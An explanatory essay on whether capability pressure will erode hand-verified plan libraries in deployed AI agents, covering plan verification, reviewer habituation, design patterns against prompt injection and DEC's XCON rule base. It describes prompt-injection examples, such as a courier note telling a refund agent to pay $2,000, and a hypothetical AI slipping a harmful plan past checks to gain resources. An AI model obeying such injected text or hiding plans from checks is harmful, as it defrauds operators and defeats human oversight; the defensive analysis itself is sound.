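# Will capability pressure erode hand-verified plan libraries in deployed AI agents?

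## Plan libraries, hand verification and plans written at run time

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as looking up a record, sending an email or moving money, and responding to the results. Most of the agents that companies deployed in 2025 and 2026 use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to interpret requests and operate other software. Some agents may only follow plans that people wrote or checked beforehand. In others, the model writes the plan, or chooses each next step, while it handles the request, which is called runtime generation.

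The choice belongs to the operator, the organisation that deploys the agent, pays for it and bears the consequences of its errors. An operator with a strict library lets the agent act only through plans that a person has approved, and passes every other request to staff. In a mixed system, the agent uses a stored plan when one fits the request and otherwise generates one at run time. Strict libraries are decades older than language models. Whether operators will keep them as models improve depends on the benefits and drawbacks of the restriction.

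### The form of a plan

A plan is a sequence of steps, possibly with branches, that an agent follows to reach a goal. A plan library is the set of stored plans the agent selects from. Both terms are defined precisely in research on belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, a design that grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human intention. A BDI agent's beliefs are its information about the world, which may be wrong or out of date. Its desires are the outcomes it should bring about, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to.

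Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, give each stored plan a body, which lists the actions or subgoals, and two conditions. The invocation condition names the event that triggers the plan, and the precondition states what must hold before the agent can run it. Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, write this more compactly as φ[α]ψ, which means that α is a reasonable plan for achieving the goal ψ when the agent believes φ.

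Take an online shop whose customer-service agent handles refunds. One plan in its library might look like this:

- Goal (ψ): settle a customer's refund request.
- Applies when (φ): the order belongs to the signed-in customer, it arrived no more than 30 days ago, the item cost $200 or less, and the shop has not already refunded it.
- Steps (α):
  1. Email the customer a return label.
  2. Wait for the warehouse to record the parcel. If 14 days pass without it, tell the customer that the request has lapsed, and stop.
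  3. Pay the purchase price back to the card that paid for the order.
  4. Email the customer a confirmation.
- If any step fails: pass the case to a member of staff.

The shop would have other plans for the same goal. One might cover items that arrive broken, which make little sense to return. Another, for orders above $200, might have a single step that alerts a manager.

*On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) describes how a typical BDI program picks among such plans. When an event arrives, the program collects every plan whose trigger matches it, drops those whose condition is false, and runs one of the rest. If that plan fails, the program tries another that still applies. If none is left, the goal fails. With a strict library, a person then takes over.

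Agents were built this way mainly for speed, not safety. *Planning in BDI agents* (Meneguzzi and de Silva, 2013) explains that planning from scratch meant searching through possible sequences of actions for one that would reach the goal, which was too slow for agents that had to react quickly. Stored plans were fast, but an agent without a suitable one was stuck where a planning agent could have built a new one. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (Léveillé, 2025) also describes writing the plans as tedious and highly error-prone. Speed is now a much weaker reason to use stored plans for an agent like the shop's, since a language model can draft a plausible refund plan in seconds. Operators who still insist on stored plans mostly do so for control.

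### What a person checks

Hand verification means that a competent person examines and approves a plan before the agent may use it. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a similar role, called the "Verifier". Before anything runs, a human expert or a second program checks whether the plan's steps are logically sound, comply with security rules and serve the objective.

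A reviewer of the refund plan would check whether the payment comes after the parcel arrives, and whether the customer could swap the card in step 3 halfway through the conversation. They would also look for cases that the condition lets through by mistake. Here, the condition doesn't exclude made-to-order goods, which many shops refuse to take back. The definition requires a *competent* person because someone who knows software but not the shop's terms of sale would probably miss this gap.

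Testing means running the plan on sample requests and comparing the results with the expected ones. This catches faults that reading misses, such as a payment service that rejects an amount with a comma in it, but it covers only the cases the tester thought to try. The number of possible cases grows quickly. Winikoff and Cranefield give a toy example in which a goal has two plans, one made of actions a, b and c and the other of actions d and e. If no action can fail, there are two possible runs. If any action can fail, and the program tries the other plan when the first one fails, there are 10 possible runs that start with the three-action plan and 9 that start with the two-action plan, or 19 in all. They found that failure handling increased the number of possible runs far more than they had expected, and that BDI programs have many more paths than ordinary programs of similar size.

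The same arithmetic limits hand verification, because a reviewer who reads two plans separately has not read the 19 possible runs. Each plan looks fine on its own, but the shop's agent could pay the refund, fail to send the confirmation email, and fall back on the plan for broken items, which pays again. The refund plan above avoids this because it passes every failure to staff. That rule reduces the toy example from 19 runs to 7, but gives staff more cases to deal with.

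Model checking replaces the sample with a complete search. A program works through every possible execution of a system, or of a model of it, and checks whether a property written in formal logic holds in all of them. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, applied the technique to BDI-style agents that controlled, among other things, satellites and a car's cruise control. They worked out what information could reach the agent and had the checker explore every combination of it. In their notation, they proved □B¬bad (at all future moments, the agent believes that nothing bad happens) rather than □¬bad (at all future moments, nothing bad happens), which would require a faithful model of the outside world.

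A checker could therefore prove that the shop's agent never pays a refund that it believes the shop has already paid. But if the payment records lag by an hour, a customer can still get the money twice. The proof would also not cover the rule on made-to-order goods unless somebody had written that rule down as a property. The method needs plans in a formal language, because a plan written in everyday English, which a language model interprets as it runs, has no exact meaning for the checker to explore. In 2014 Winikoff and Cranefield judged formal methods for agents not yet ready for real-world use. For an ordinary business process like refunds, having a person read the plan is by far the easiest of these checks to arrange, and the only one that tests whether the plan is a good idea.

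### From one fixed action to free choice

Designs for language-model agents differ in how much control the designer leaves to the model, which *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) calls autonomy. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes "workflows", in which predefined code directs the model and its tools, from "agents", in which the model directs itself. The word "agent" in its wider sense covers both, and a finer scale is more useful here. As an example, a customer who bought a lamp three weeks ago might find that it doesn't suit the room and ask the shop for a refund.

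In the most restricted design, the model selects one action from a predefined list. For example, it reads a customer's message and outputs "start a return", and ordinary code does everything else without showing the model what happens next. If the customer adds that the bank has since closed the card they paid with, and no action on the list covers that, the agent cannot help.

In a fixed workflow, the model does several jobs in an order that programmers have set. The model first classifies a message, perhaps as a refund request, which Anthropic uses as an example of a category that deserves its own process. Code then looks up the order and checks the 30-day limit to decide whether to issue the refund, and the model drafts the reply. A plan library fits either of these restricted designs, since the "action" that a model selects can be a whole stored plan, and a stored plan can call the model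 for a single step.

Plan-then-execute gives the model more freedom. The model reads the request and writes a complete list of steps before it looks at anything else, and a separate component carries out the list unchanged. For the lamp, the list might be to find the order, check the delivery date, send a label and refund the price when the lamp arrives. The model can also write a plan for requests that nobody at the shop foresaw, such as returning one lamp out of a pair bought with a voucher. The design is weak when the facts differ from what the plan allowed for. If the order lookup shows that the lamp was a gift bought from someone else's account, and the list has no branch for gifts, the agent must either stop or continue with a plan that no longer fits.

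At the free end, the model chooses an action, reads the result and chooses the next action, until it marks the task complete. Developers call this a ReAct loop, short for "reason and act". Such an agent could discover that the lamp was a gift, look up the shop's policy on gifts and offer store credit, although nobody had written a procedure for it, but it could also offer credit that the shop never gives.

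Hand verification gets harder along this scale. A person can check a stored plan once, and the agent can then reuse it for thousands of customers. Plan-then-execute produces a new plan for every request, so someone would have to read each one, and people who approve things all day get careless. A ReAct loop has no complete plan to read until the work is over.

### Why operators restrict their agents

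One reason is predictability. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks because they behave consistently, and warns that self-directing agents cost more and can compound their own errors. Another reason is auditing. A plan that exists before the work starts records what the agent was supposed to do, and Del Rosario and colleagues consider such a record essential in fields such as finance. The shop's accountant can check any payment against the refund plan to see whether it should have been made. Both arguments are practitioners' advice, not measurements, but the reasoning seems sound.

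The most technical reason is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads. Suppose the agent checks a parcel's tracking page, and someone has typed into the courier's notes that the shop must refund this customer $2,000 by bank transfer. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so it may follow the note as if the user had given the instruction (*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, 2026).

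In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six patterns for building agents that resist these attacks by design, each at some loss of usefulness. The patterns restrict the agent so that, once it has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any action with harmful consequences. The researchers accept that training and filters make attacks harder, but note that neither guarantees safety. They thought it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on the current class of language models could offer a reliable guarantee. Better models may well fall for fewer injections, but that does not rule out a successful attack.

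The action-selector pattern is the most restricted design on the scale above. It is immune to instructions hidden in tool results because the model never reads those results. But for an assistant that sorts a user's files, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that a fixed set of commands loses most of the benefit of using a language model. In their example of a furniture shop's chatbot, the system compares each message with a list of approved requests, so it refuses honest customers who ask for something the developers didn't anticipate.

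Plan-then-execute gives a weaker guarantee. Hidden text cannot add or replace steps in the plan, a property called control-flow integrity, but it can still corrupt the data those steps handle. If a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to the boss, a hostile calendar entry can change the body of that email but cannot make the assistant send another. How much capability the pattern loses depends on the task. An agent that answers questions from a database can no longer look at a result and judge whether it needs another query. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expected little loss for an email and calendar assistant, because the right sequence of actions seldom depends on what the emails contain. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) also notes that a fixed plan may keep agents from finishing some tasks in a changing environment, and proposes letting the plan change under supervision.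 Code-then-execute, a variant in which the model writes a short computer program instead of a list, also protects the sequence of steps but not the data passing through them.

Neither guarantee requires a person to approve the plan. A plan the model wrote five seconds ago protects against the courier's note as well as one a manager approved last year, because both existed before the agent read the note. On this evidence, prompt injection is a reason to settle plans before the agent reads untrusted text, but only sometimes a reason to have people write them.

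Plan-then-execute does not protect against hostile instructions in the request itself, because the model has to read the request in order to plan. This matters in customer service. For the furniture shop's chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat the customer's own message as the main danger, whether the customer is dishonest or has pasted in text from an attacker. If a customer writes that the refund limit rose to $2,000 this morning, the model reads that claim while it is deciding what to do. With a stored library, such a message can at worst trigger the wrong stored plan, and ordinary code can still check that plan's condition against the order records. The protection weakens wherever the model, rather than code, judges a condition. If the model decides whether an item is broken, a persuasive customer can get a refund without sending anything back.

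In the context-minimization pattern, the system deletes the customer's message from the model's input before the model writes its reply. Any instructions the customer planted for the reply therefore have no effect, but the reply also cannot respond to specific details in the message.

### Expert systems as a precedent

Companies have tried to run software on large hand-written libraries before, in the form of expert systems. These programs apply knowledge written down by specialists, usually as if-then rules, to a narrow task. A rule for the shop might be "if the item is made to order and not faulty, refuse the refund." The program compares its rules with the facts it has, applies one that matches, adds the conclusion to the facts, and repeats until it reaches an answer. XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to configure customers' orders, is among the best-known expert systems.

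The upkeep closely resembles that of a plan library. In both cases, people write the entries, a program selects among them, and the system can do only what someone has written down. Someone has to add entries when the business changes and notice when a new entry conflicts with an old one.

A rule is much smaller than a plan, though. Each rule contributes a single conclusion, and the system's behaviour results from a chain of rules that nobody wrote out as a whole. A plan sets out the whole course of action, so a reviewer can read it from start to finish. This may make plans easier to maintain. Rao and Georgeff report that in an air-combat simulation, replacing FORTRAN rules that modelled pilots' reasoning with plans cut the time needed to change tactics from two months to less than a day. This is one case, reported by researchers who were promoting the approach, and the switch also replaced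 a low-level programming language with a much friendlier one. It is still a reason to be cautious about assuming that plan libraries are as hard to maintain as expert systems.

The other difference is that a language model now selects the plan. An expert system could apply a rule only when the facts arrived in the form the rule specified. A complaint that "the arm of the sofa came ripped" matched nothing until somebody had coded it as damage. A language model connects that sentence to the plan for broken items without help, so a library of the same size can serve more of the people who write in. But a language model may not make the same choice every time it is given the same facts and settings, as a rule matcher does. The model can also pick a plausible but wrong plan, and checking the plans themselves, however carefully, will not prevent that.

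## What erosion means and why it is expected

Erosion is a fall over time in the share of an agent's actions that come from hand-verified plans, or in how thoroughly people check those plans. The definition has two parts because either can fall without the other. For example, the shop's agent might still take every action from an approved plan after the manager has started approving changes without reading them. A mixed system that took 60% of its actions from checked plans last year and takes 60% this year has not eroded, provided people check the plans as thoroughly as before.

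The suspected cause is capability pressure, the incentive to loosen a restriction because a more capable model could do more, or work more cheaply, without it.

### Four forms and their signs

The easiest form of erosion to introduce is a fallback. In Dialogflow CX, Google's software for building customer-service agents, designers write conversation flows in advance, and a request that fits none of them triggers a "no-match" event. Google Cloud's *Generative fallback* explains how to have a language model answer these requests, which takes one checkbox. Letting a model write a reply is less dangerous than letting it make a payment, but the reply can still promise a refund the company doesn't owe. According to Google Cloud's *Generative versus deterministic*, fixed flows take longer to design but suit agents whose responses need explicit control.

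This form of erosion shows up as a fall in the share of actions that come from checked plans, which an operator can calculate from the agent's logs. Counting payments separately helps, because a single count gives a $200 refund the same weight as a confirmation email.

In the second form, the library stays, but the model treats its plans as advice. It can open the refund plan, follow most of it and skip a step that seems unnecessary. Microsoft's agent-building product, Copilot Studio, has a setting called generative orchestration, which lets the model select and order tools, knowledge sources and "topics" (conversation paths written by a builder). Robinson and Geiszler write in *A New Way of Building! Child Agents, Instructions, and Descriptions* that new agents use this setting by default and that builders need not define every path in advance. A log of which plans the model opened would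 not show this kind of erosion, so the operator has to compare the agent's steps with the plan's and track how often they differ. A refund paid before the parcel arrives counts as a deviation even if the model had a good reason.

Less thorough review is harder to notice because reviewers keep approving the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list some warning signs. Review time drops while the approval rate stays the same, or review time doesn't rise when the work gets more complex. Reviewers overrule the agent less often. They also miss "canaries", which are errors planted to test their attention.

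The best numbers come from software, where people review code changes that AI agents propose. Reviewing code is different from approving plans, but it provides a large record of people repeatedly deciding whether to approve a machine's work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews over seven months. From the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last tenth, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of changes written by humans fell over the same period.

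The median time between a change's submission and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly to longer queues. An operator who tracked only elapsed time would have concluded that its reviewers were becoming more careful. The better measure is active review time per changed plan, which is the number of minutes a competent person spends reviewing it.

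Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation for more approvals and fewer comments, but better code would have the same effect, and they did not directly measure whether the code was improving. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when short of time, so habit is plausibly part of the explanation. Planting errors would be a clearer test, since a careful reviewer should catch them however good the rest of the work is.

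*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), however, cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt their agents more often. Their attention may have shifted rather than disappeared. For a plan library this is still erosion, because an interruption comes after the agent has started to act.

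The last form is abandonment, in which the operator retires the library or stops updating it and lets it fall out of use. Microsoft's newer authoring environment shows how this could happen without anyone deciding against checked plans. Microsoft's *Agents overview* says that builders now describe the agent in plain language and the system generates the configuration, so they no longer write topics, flows and branches. The older way of building remains available. An operator can spot abandonment when the library accounts for almost none of the agent's actions, or when nobody has edited it since the shop last changed its terms of sale.

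### Cases that strain the definition

If a language model writes the refund plan and the manager approves it, the plan is hand-verified, because the definition concerns who checked it, not who wrote it. In *Compiled AI* (2026), a model writes the code for a workflow once, the code passes checks on security, syntax, execution and accuracy, and it then runs without the model directing it. If software does all the checking, such a plan is not hand-verified, and a shop that replaced the manager's approval with this method would have eroded its library. Its agent might be just as predictable as before, so erosion is not always a loss of safety.

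Combined plans are harder to classify. The shop might have one approved plan for changing a customer's delivery address and another for resending a parcel that never arrived. If the agent runs the first and then the second, anyone who gets into a customer's account can have free goods sent to a new address. The combination is itself a plan, and if the model assembled it at run time, nobody checked it. Its actions should count as hand-verified only if a reviewer approved that sequence or a rule that allows it. Software can't yet check such combinations reliably in the reviewer's place. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and checking agents' behaviour, found no study that gave guarantees before execution for plans assembled at run time. It proposes checking templates in advance and then testing whether each new plan conforms to one.

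A library can be in perfect order but handle only a tenth of requests. If staff handle the rest, the library is strict but has poor coverage (the share of requests for which it holds a suitable plan). Nothing has eroded, because every action the agent takes still comes from a checked plan. If a model handles the rest by runtime generation, the share of actions from checked plans is low, and it has eroded only if it used to be higher. An operator's report that gives only the number of approved plans would not distinguish the two cases.

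### The argument for erosion

The case that strict libraries will loosen has five premises:

1. Keeping a library current costs more as it grows and as its domain changes.
2. Requests keep arriving that no stored plan fits.
3. Those gaps cost the operator money, in staff time or lost customers.
4. Runtime generation fills the gaps ever more cheaply and reliably.
5. Operators follow the cost, and little binds them not to.

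Some invented figures show how the premises fit together. Say that 50 customers a year ask the shop about refunds on gifts. Writing, checking and updating a plan for them costs $500 a year, or $10 a request. Staff can deal with each one for $6. Generation costs 20 cents, plus a 1% chance of a mistake that costs $100, so it averages $1.20. In general, generation is the cheapest option when

g + pL < h and g + pL < w/n,

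where g is the cost of generating a plan, p the chance of a costly mistake, L the loss from one, h the cost of a staff member handling the request, w the yearly cost of a stored plan and n the number of requests it would serve. Better models lower g and p.

The argument is strongest for rare requests. Few customers share the cost of a stored plan, so the cost per request, w/n, is high even if upkeep is cheap and premise 1 is wrong. For common requests, w/n is low. If 50,000 customers a year return ordinary goods, a $500 plan costs one cent per request, and the shop has little reason to replace it. The five premises therefore predict a fallback much more directly than abandonment. They give less reason to expect thinner review, though reviewers will have less time for each change if the library grows faster than its staff.

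The result also depends heavily on L. If a mistake costs $10,000, generation averages $100.20 a request and staff keep the work. A model a hundred times more reliable would bring the average back to $1.20, but the operator would have to know it was that reliable. By a standard rule of thumb, if n cases produce no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Confirming a rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 error-free cases, or 600 years at 50 cases a year. Simulated requests would shorten this a lot, provided they resemble the real ones.

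Premise 5 can be false even if the first four are true. If a regulator, an insurer or a customer's contract requires approved plans, the library will stay strict.

### Gwern's argument and its critics

The five premises rest on a broader claim that competition favours AI systems with fewer restrictions. The independent writer Gwern Branwen defends this claim in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing against a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates a good route and leaves the driving to a person. Such a system is called a "tool AI", while an "agent AI" acts on its own conclusions.

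Gwern argues on economic grounds that the person becomes the bottleneck. If human oversight takes half the time a trading system needs to reach a decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. People may also stop adding much. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer assistance, the humans at first chose most of the moves. Gwern says that from around 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

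A second argument is that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own data and experiments learns more than one that passively receives them. The Go program AlphaGo began by predicting human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always decline to act, so it can do whatever a tool can, as long as it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

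*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion without relying on markets. A tool AI asked for the best plan may propose using itself as an agent, because it is one of its owner's most effective resources.

Only part of this carries over to plan libraries. An agent with a strict library already acts, often without waiting for anyone, so the bottleneck appears only when it passes a request to staff or when a plan needs changing. The argument about learning carries over poorly, because an operator can buy a model that learned by acting freely and still restrict what it does at work. The short proof has a counterpart, since a mixed system can run every plan in a strict library, but such a system may also override a good plan with a worse one, and an attacker can exploit any extra freedom.

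Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to persist. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) offers the main alternative, in which general intelligence is a comprehensive set of AI services instead of a single agent. Gwern lists the report as a dissent, reading it as a prediction that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

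Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object more directly in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that if a person must approve every action, the approval usually becomes a formality or a less safe competitor wins, but they deny that control as a whole must fail in the same way. They argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and that companies stop racing to cut safety once regulation makes them pay for the harm. Their example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo outlasted Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber's unit, which was notorious for its lax safety culture.

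Four car companies are a small sample, and shops have no licence to automate refunds that an agency could revoke. The objection is also a better reason to expect operators to keep some form of control than to expect them to keep curated plans. Narayanan and Kapoor list auditing, monitoring and limits on access among the alternatives to approving each action, and an operator could adopt all of those while dropping its library. Their complaint about constant approval doesn't apply to a library, though, because people approve its plans in advance.

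Even people who propose restrictions expect trouble keeping them. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Schulman (2023) suggested that AI systems should ask for approval before any consequential action and make sure the human understands the reasons, perhaps with a quiz. He predicted a lot of pressure to drop the requirement because it would slow things down.

The opposite hope is that confinement could make even a very capable system safe to use. In a short LessWrong post, *Suggestion for safe AI structure (Curated Transparent Decisions)*, Gregory (2023) proposes an AI that produces only graphs of its reasoning. Training would reward accurate facts, consistent logic and completeness, regardless of whether anyone acts on the result, so that the AI gains nothing by hiding a bad plan. Other systems would then add the expected consequences, check each step of the logic and remove harmful steps. A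 non-AI system would carry out the remaining steps.

Gregory soon pointed out that the AI might accept a lower reward now to gain resources that bring higher rewards later, which would give it a reason to slip a harmful plan past the checks. Another commenter noted that nearly the whole problem lies in the step that removes harmful actions. There is also the risk that no useful plan survives the checks, which is the most extreme form of the coverage problem. The post is a sketch about deception, not cost, so it gives an operator no reason to keep the restriction when a competitor has dropped it.

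### Rival predictions

Strict libraries could also last, change into something else, or fail for reasons unrelated to better models. An operator's records would look different in each case.

| Prediction | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Capability pressure loosens the library | The operator adds generation while the library is still well maintained |
| The library dies of neglect | Edits stop and coverage falls first, with or without generation |
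| The library survives but the human check does not | Nearly all actions come from approved plans, while active review time falls and reviewers miss planted errors |
| Checking moves from plans to constraints | Fewer actions come from approved plans, while people spend more time reviewing rules |
| The strict library persists | All actions come from well-checked plans, although cheap generation is available |

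Neglect can erode a plan library even if AI does not improve. For example, the person who understood the library leaves, the shop changes its returns policy, and staff learn to work around the agent. Early expert systems are a useful test of this because they declined before runtime generation by language models existed.

Mitchell and colleagues give the reasoning behind the third prediction. People who supervise an automated system get less practice at the task itself, so they become worse at noticing when the system is wrong. The paper is mainly concerned with people who watch agents work. Someone who reads a few changed plans a week has an easier job, but the danger grows if a model drafts hundreds of those changes.

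A constraint is a condition that every acceptable plan must satisfy, such as "never refund more than the customer paid". *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that checks a structured plan against formal specifications before the plan runs and enforces those specifications during the run. The plans can have branches and sub-plans, as real refund policies do. With such a system, people could approve a short list of constraints and let the model write plans that comply with them. This would count as erosion under the definition above, but people would still control what the agent may do.

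Hand-verified plans are most likely to persist where L is large, as in banking. *STAGE* (2026) describes a framework, under evaluation in a bank's internal pilot, in which the model makes local judgments while ordinary code decides which step comes next. A pilot cannot show that this arrangement will last, and a procedure can be run by code without anyone having properly checked it. But *STAGE* bases its case for fixed procedures on cost and reliability as well as compliance. If that case holds up, cost will sometimes give an operator a reason to keep its plans.

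## How DEC's configuration system grew and what it took to maintain

Much of the evidence that a library gets more expensive to maintain as it grows comes from one expert system, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used for most of the 1980s to check and complete orders for its computers. It began as a research project named R1, and DEC renamed it XCON.

### The task and its rules

DEC let customers put a computer together from a long list of options, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. An order might name a processor, memory and disk drives but leave out a cable or cabinet that the machine needed. DEC's technical editors looked for such gaps and wrote instructions for the technicians who assembled the machine. DEC tried three times to automate this work with ordinary software and failed. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) wrote in *Expert Systems* that the attempts failed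 partly because programmers struggled to see how the pieces of such a program affected each other, or to extend it as they learned more.

McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, recounts how work on R1 started at Carnegie Mellon University in December 1978, with the specialists' knowledge written as separate if-then rules. Given a purchase order, R1 added whatever was missing and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. Neumann (1988), in *Configuration Expert Systems*, gives an example of a rule, which in plain English amounts to this:

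> If the program is assigning power supplies, a cabinet holds a certain type of circuit module in a known position, the cabinet has room for a power supply but none is available, and the components' voltage and frequency are known, then find a power supply that matches them and add it to the order.

The rule refers only to facts in "working memory", not to other rules. Working memory is a shared record of the order and everything the program has decided so far. Each step applies one rule and updates this record, so different rules may match next. A typical order took about 1,000 steps.

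Many rules were longer. The University of Auckland's course notes, *Configuring the Computer System*, reproduce a rule for placing one type of disk drive in a cabinet. The rule has 14 conditions and five actions, and one condition excludes five computer models by name.

### From 250 rules to 10,000

The version of R1 McDermott demonstrated in April 1979 had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. By September it had 750. McDermott was surprised that special situations needed twice as many rules as the basic task. That autumn, six experts checked R1's output for 50 real orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. DEC started using R1 regularly in January 1980.

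R1 did much worse in regular use than the test had suggested. From May to December 1980, the staff who checked its diagrams filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The causes fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong rules, missing rules, wrong descriptions of parts, data entry errors, and misunderstandings by the person reporting the problem. If the split was exactly even, about 16% of orders exposed a wrong or missing rule. The 50 test orders had covered only a tiny fraction of possible orders. A shop that approved its refund plan after 50 trial requests would run the same risk of missing errors.

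The library shrank once, in 1980, when the Carnegie Mellon group rewrote R1 in OPS5, a newer version of its rule language, and reduced it from 750 rules to about 500. Adding knowledge bit by bit had left a lot of redundancy, and the group eliminated about 150 rules by finding more general rules or simpler methods. The rewrite took about four person-months, and McDermott expected R1 to need at least one more.

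By December 1980 R1 was back up to 850 rules. Only about 100 of the 350 new rules supplied knowledge that the problem reports had shown to be missing. The other 250 gave R1 new abilities, such as planning where cabinets should stand in a customer's room. Some of the demand for new abilities had nothing to do with new products. For example, R1 completed every incomplete order, as its designers intended, but one factory preferred to build what it could while it asked the customer about the rest. R1 therefore needed about 50 more rules to configure such orders twice, once with the missing parts and once without.

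Later counts don't quite agree. Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an edited version of a talk given in 1983 by a DEC employee, reports that XCON had about 750 rules on delivery in 1980, about 1,000 a year or so later, and 2,500 at the time of writing. KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an online history that draws on a 1984 retrospective by people who worked on the system, gives 3,300 for November 1983. The lower figure may confuse the number of rules added with the total, since Bobrow and colleagues write that DEC had *added* 2,500 rules, which with the original 750 makes 3,250.

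*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) put the total at 6,200 rules. The highest count, 10,129 in September 1988, appears in the Auckland notes, which cite *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (Barker and O'Connor, 1989), a retrospective by members of DEC's team. DEC was rewriting XCON in a new language around then, which may have changed what counted as one rule, so the last increase is hard to interpret.

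| Date | Rules (approximate) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after the first rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| 1982 | 2,000 | KubeDojo |
| 1983 | 2,500 or 3,300 | Polit; KubeDojo |
| 1986 | 3,500 | Bobrow and colleagues |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |
| September 1988 | 10,129 | University of Auckland |

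The database of parts grew even faster, from 420 entries in 1979 to about 20,000 by Neumann's account in 1988. The first 420 took about three person-months to collect, because DEC had no single source for the eight to ten facts R1 needed about each part. At that pace, 20,000 parts would take about 12 person-years.

### Twelve changes a day

DEC also had to keep changing its existing rules. Soloway and colleagues put XCON's churn, the share of a library's entries that must be changed each year, at about 50%. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, cite a DEC estimate of 40 to 50%. They built a similar system at AT&T, where the rate for some products came close to DEC's.

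Changing half of 6,200 rules a year means 3,100 changes, or about 12 per working day. At 40%, it would be about 10. If a reviewer needed half an hour to read and approve each change, 12 changes would take six hours, which is a day's work for one person. Reading the changes would therefore have been manageable for a company of DEC's size, even with the largest rule base of its kind described in such detail. Working out what else each change would affect took more effort.

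New products caused much of the churn. Whenever DEC launched a computer, somebody had to decide whether to add it to the disk-drive rule's list of excluded models, and do the same for every other rule with such a list. Wright and colleagues say that developers have to update the system as fast as the product changes, because salespeople have little use for a system that cannot handle a new feature. An online shop has an easier time with refunds because it decides when to change its terms of sale.

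New products explain only part of the system's growth. Bobrow and colleagues break down the 2,500 rules that DEC added to the original system. Somewhat less than 40% made major refinements to what the system already knew and another 10% made minor ones, so about half of the additions improved XCON's handling of work it was already supposed to do. About 35% dealt with new types of computer, and about 15% extended the task itself, for example to cable layouts. These figures exclude changes to existing rules and predate the rule base's growth to 6,200 rules. Still, they suggest that a company with a stable product range would have had many rules to add.

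### Why each change became harder

Adding rules was easy at first. McDermott reports that the group added the second pass and the handling of customers' special requirements with almost no change to existing rules. Each rule included the conditions for applying it, so in principle a new rule would take effect in the right situation.

One rule could affect another even if neither referred to the other. Suppose DEC adds a rule that reserves cabinet space for a new kind of disk drive. If that rule runs before the power-supply rule quoted above, the cabinet may have no room left, so the power-supply rule no longer matches and the order goes out without a power supply. The problem doesn't arise if the power-supply rule runs first. Nobody has changed the power-supply rule, and both rules look correct when a reviewer reads them separately.

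The rule language gave developers no direct way to set that order. When several rules matched, the program generally preferred the most specific one, so a new rule with more conditions could replace an old one without warning. Developers could also add conditions that held a rule back until a particular subtask had started. According to Neumann, they used various tricks over the years to force rules to run in the right order, and it became increasingly difficult to make sure the order still held after a change. Some rules also served more than one situation, so a person changing one could not be sure of its original purpose. DEC had chosen rules partly because its conventional programs were hard to understand and extend, but by 1987 it had much the same complaint about the rules.

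Wright and colleagues say that DEC's product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain, so DEC divided the rules into modules and let maintainers specialise. This makes each person's job manageable, but the person who approves a change to one module may not know enough to notice when it affects another.

### The people who maintained it

McDermott lists 12 positions in the group that DEC set up in 1980: a manager, five people to maintain and develop the program, three to collect data about parts, and three to work on how the rest of the company used it. The five who changed rules each needed about three months to become proficient in OPS5. Polit describes a more difficult handover, in which most of the group were engineers without AI expertise, none knew the original rule language, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over maintenance.

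When DEC adopted a second expert system, XSEL, to help salespeople choose components, XCON's maintainers had no time to look after it, so the company had to train more people. It then set up a formal programme with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and that a system nobody updated would soon be obsolete.

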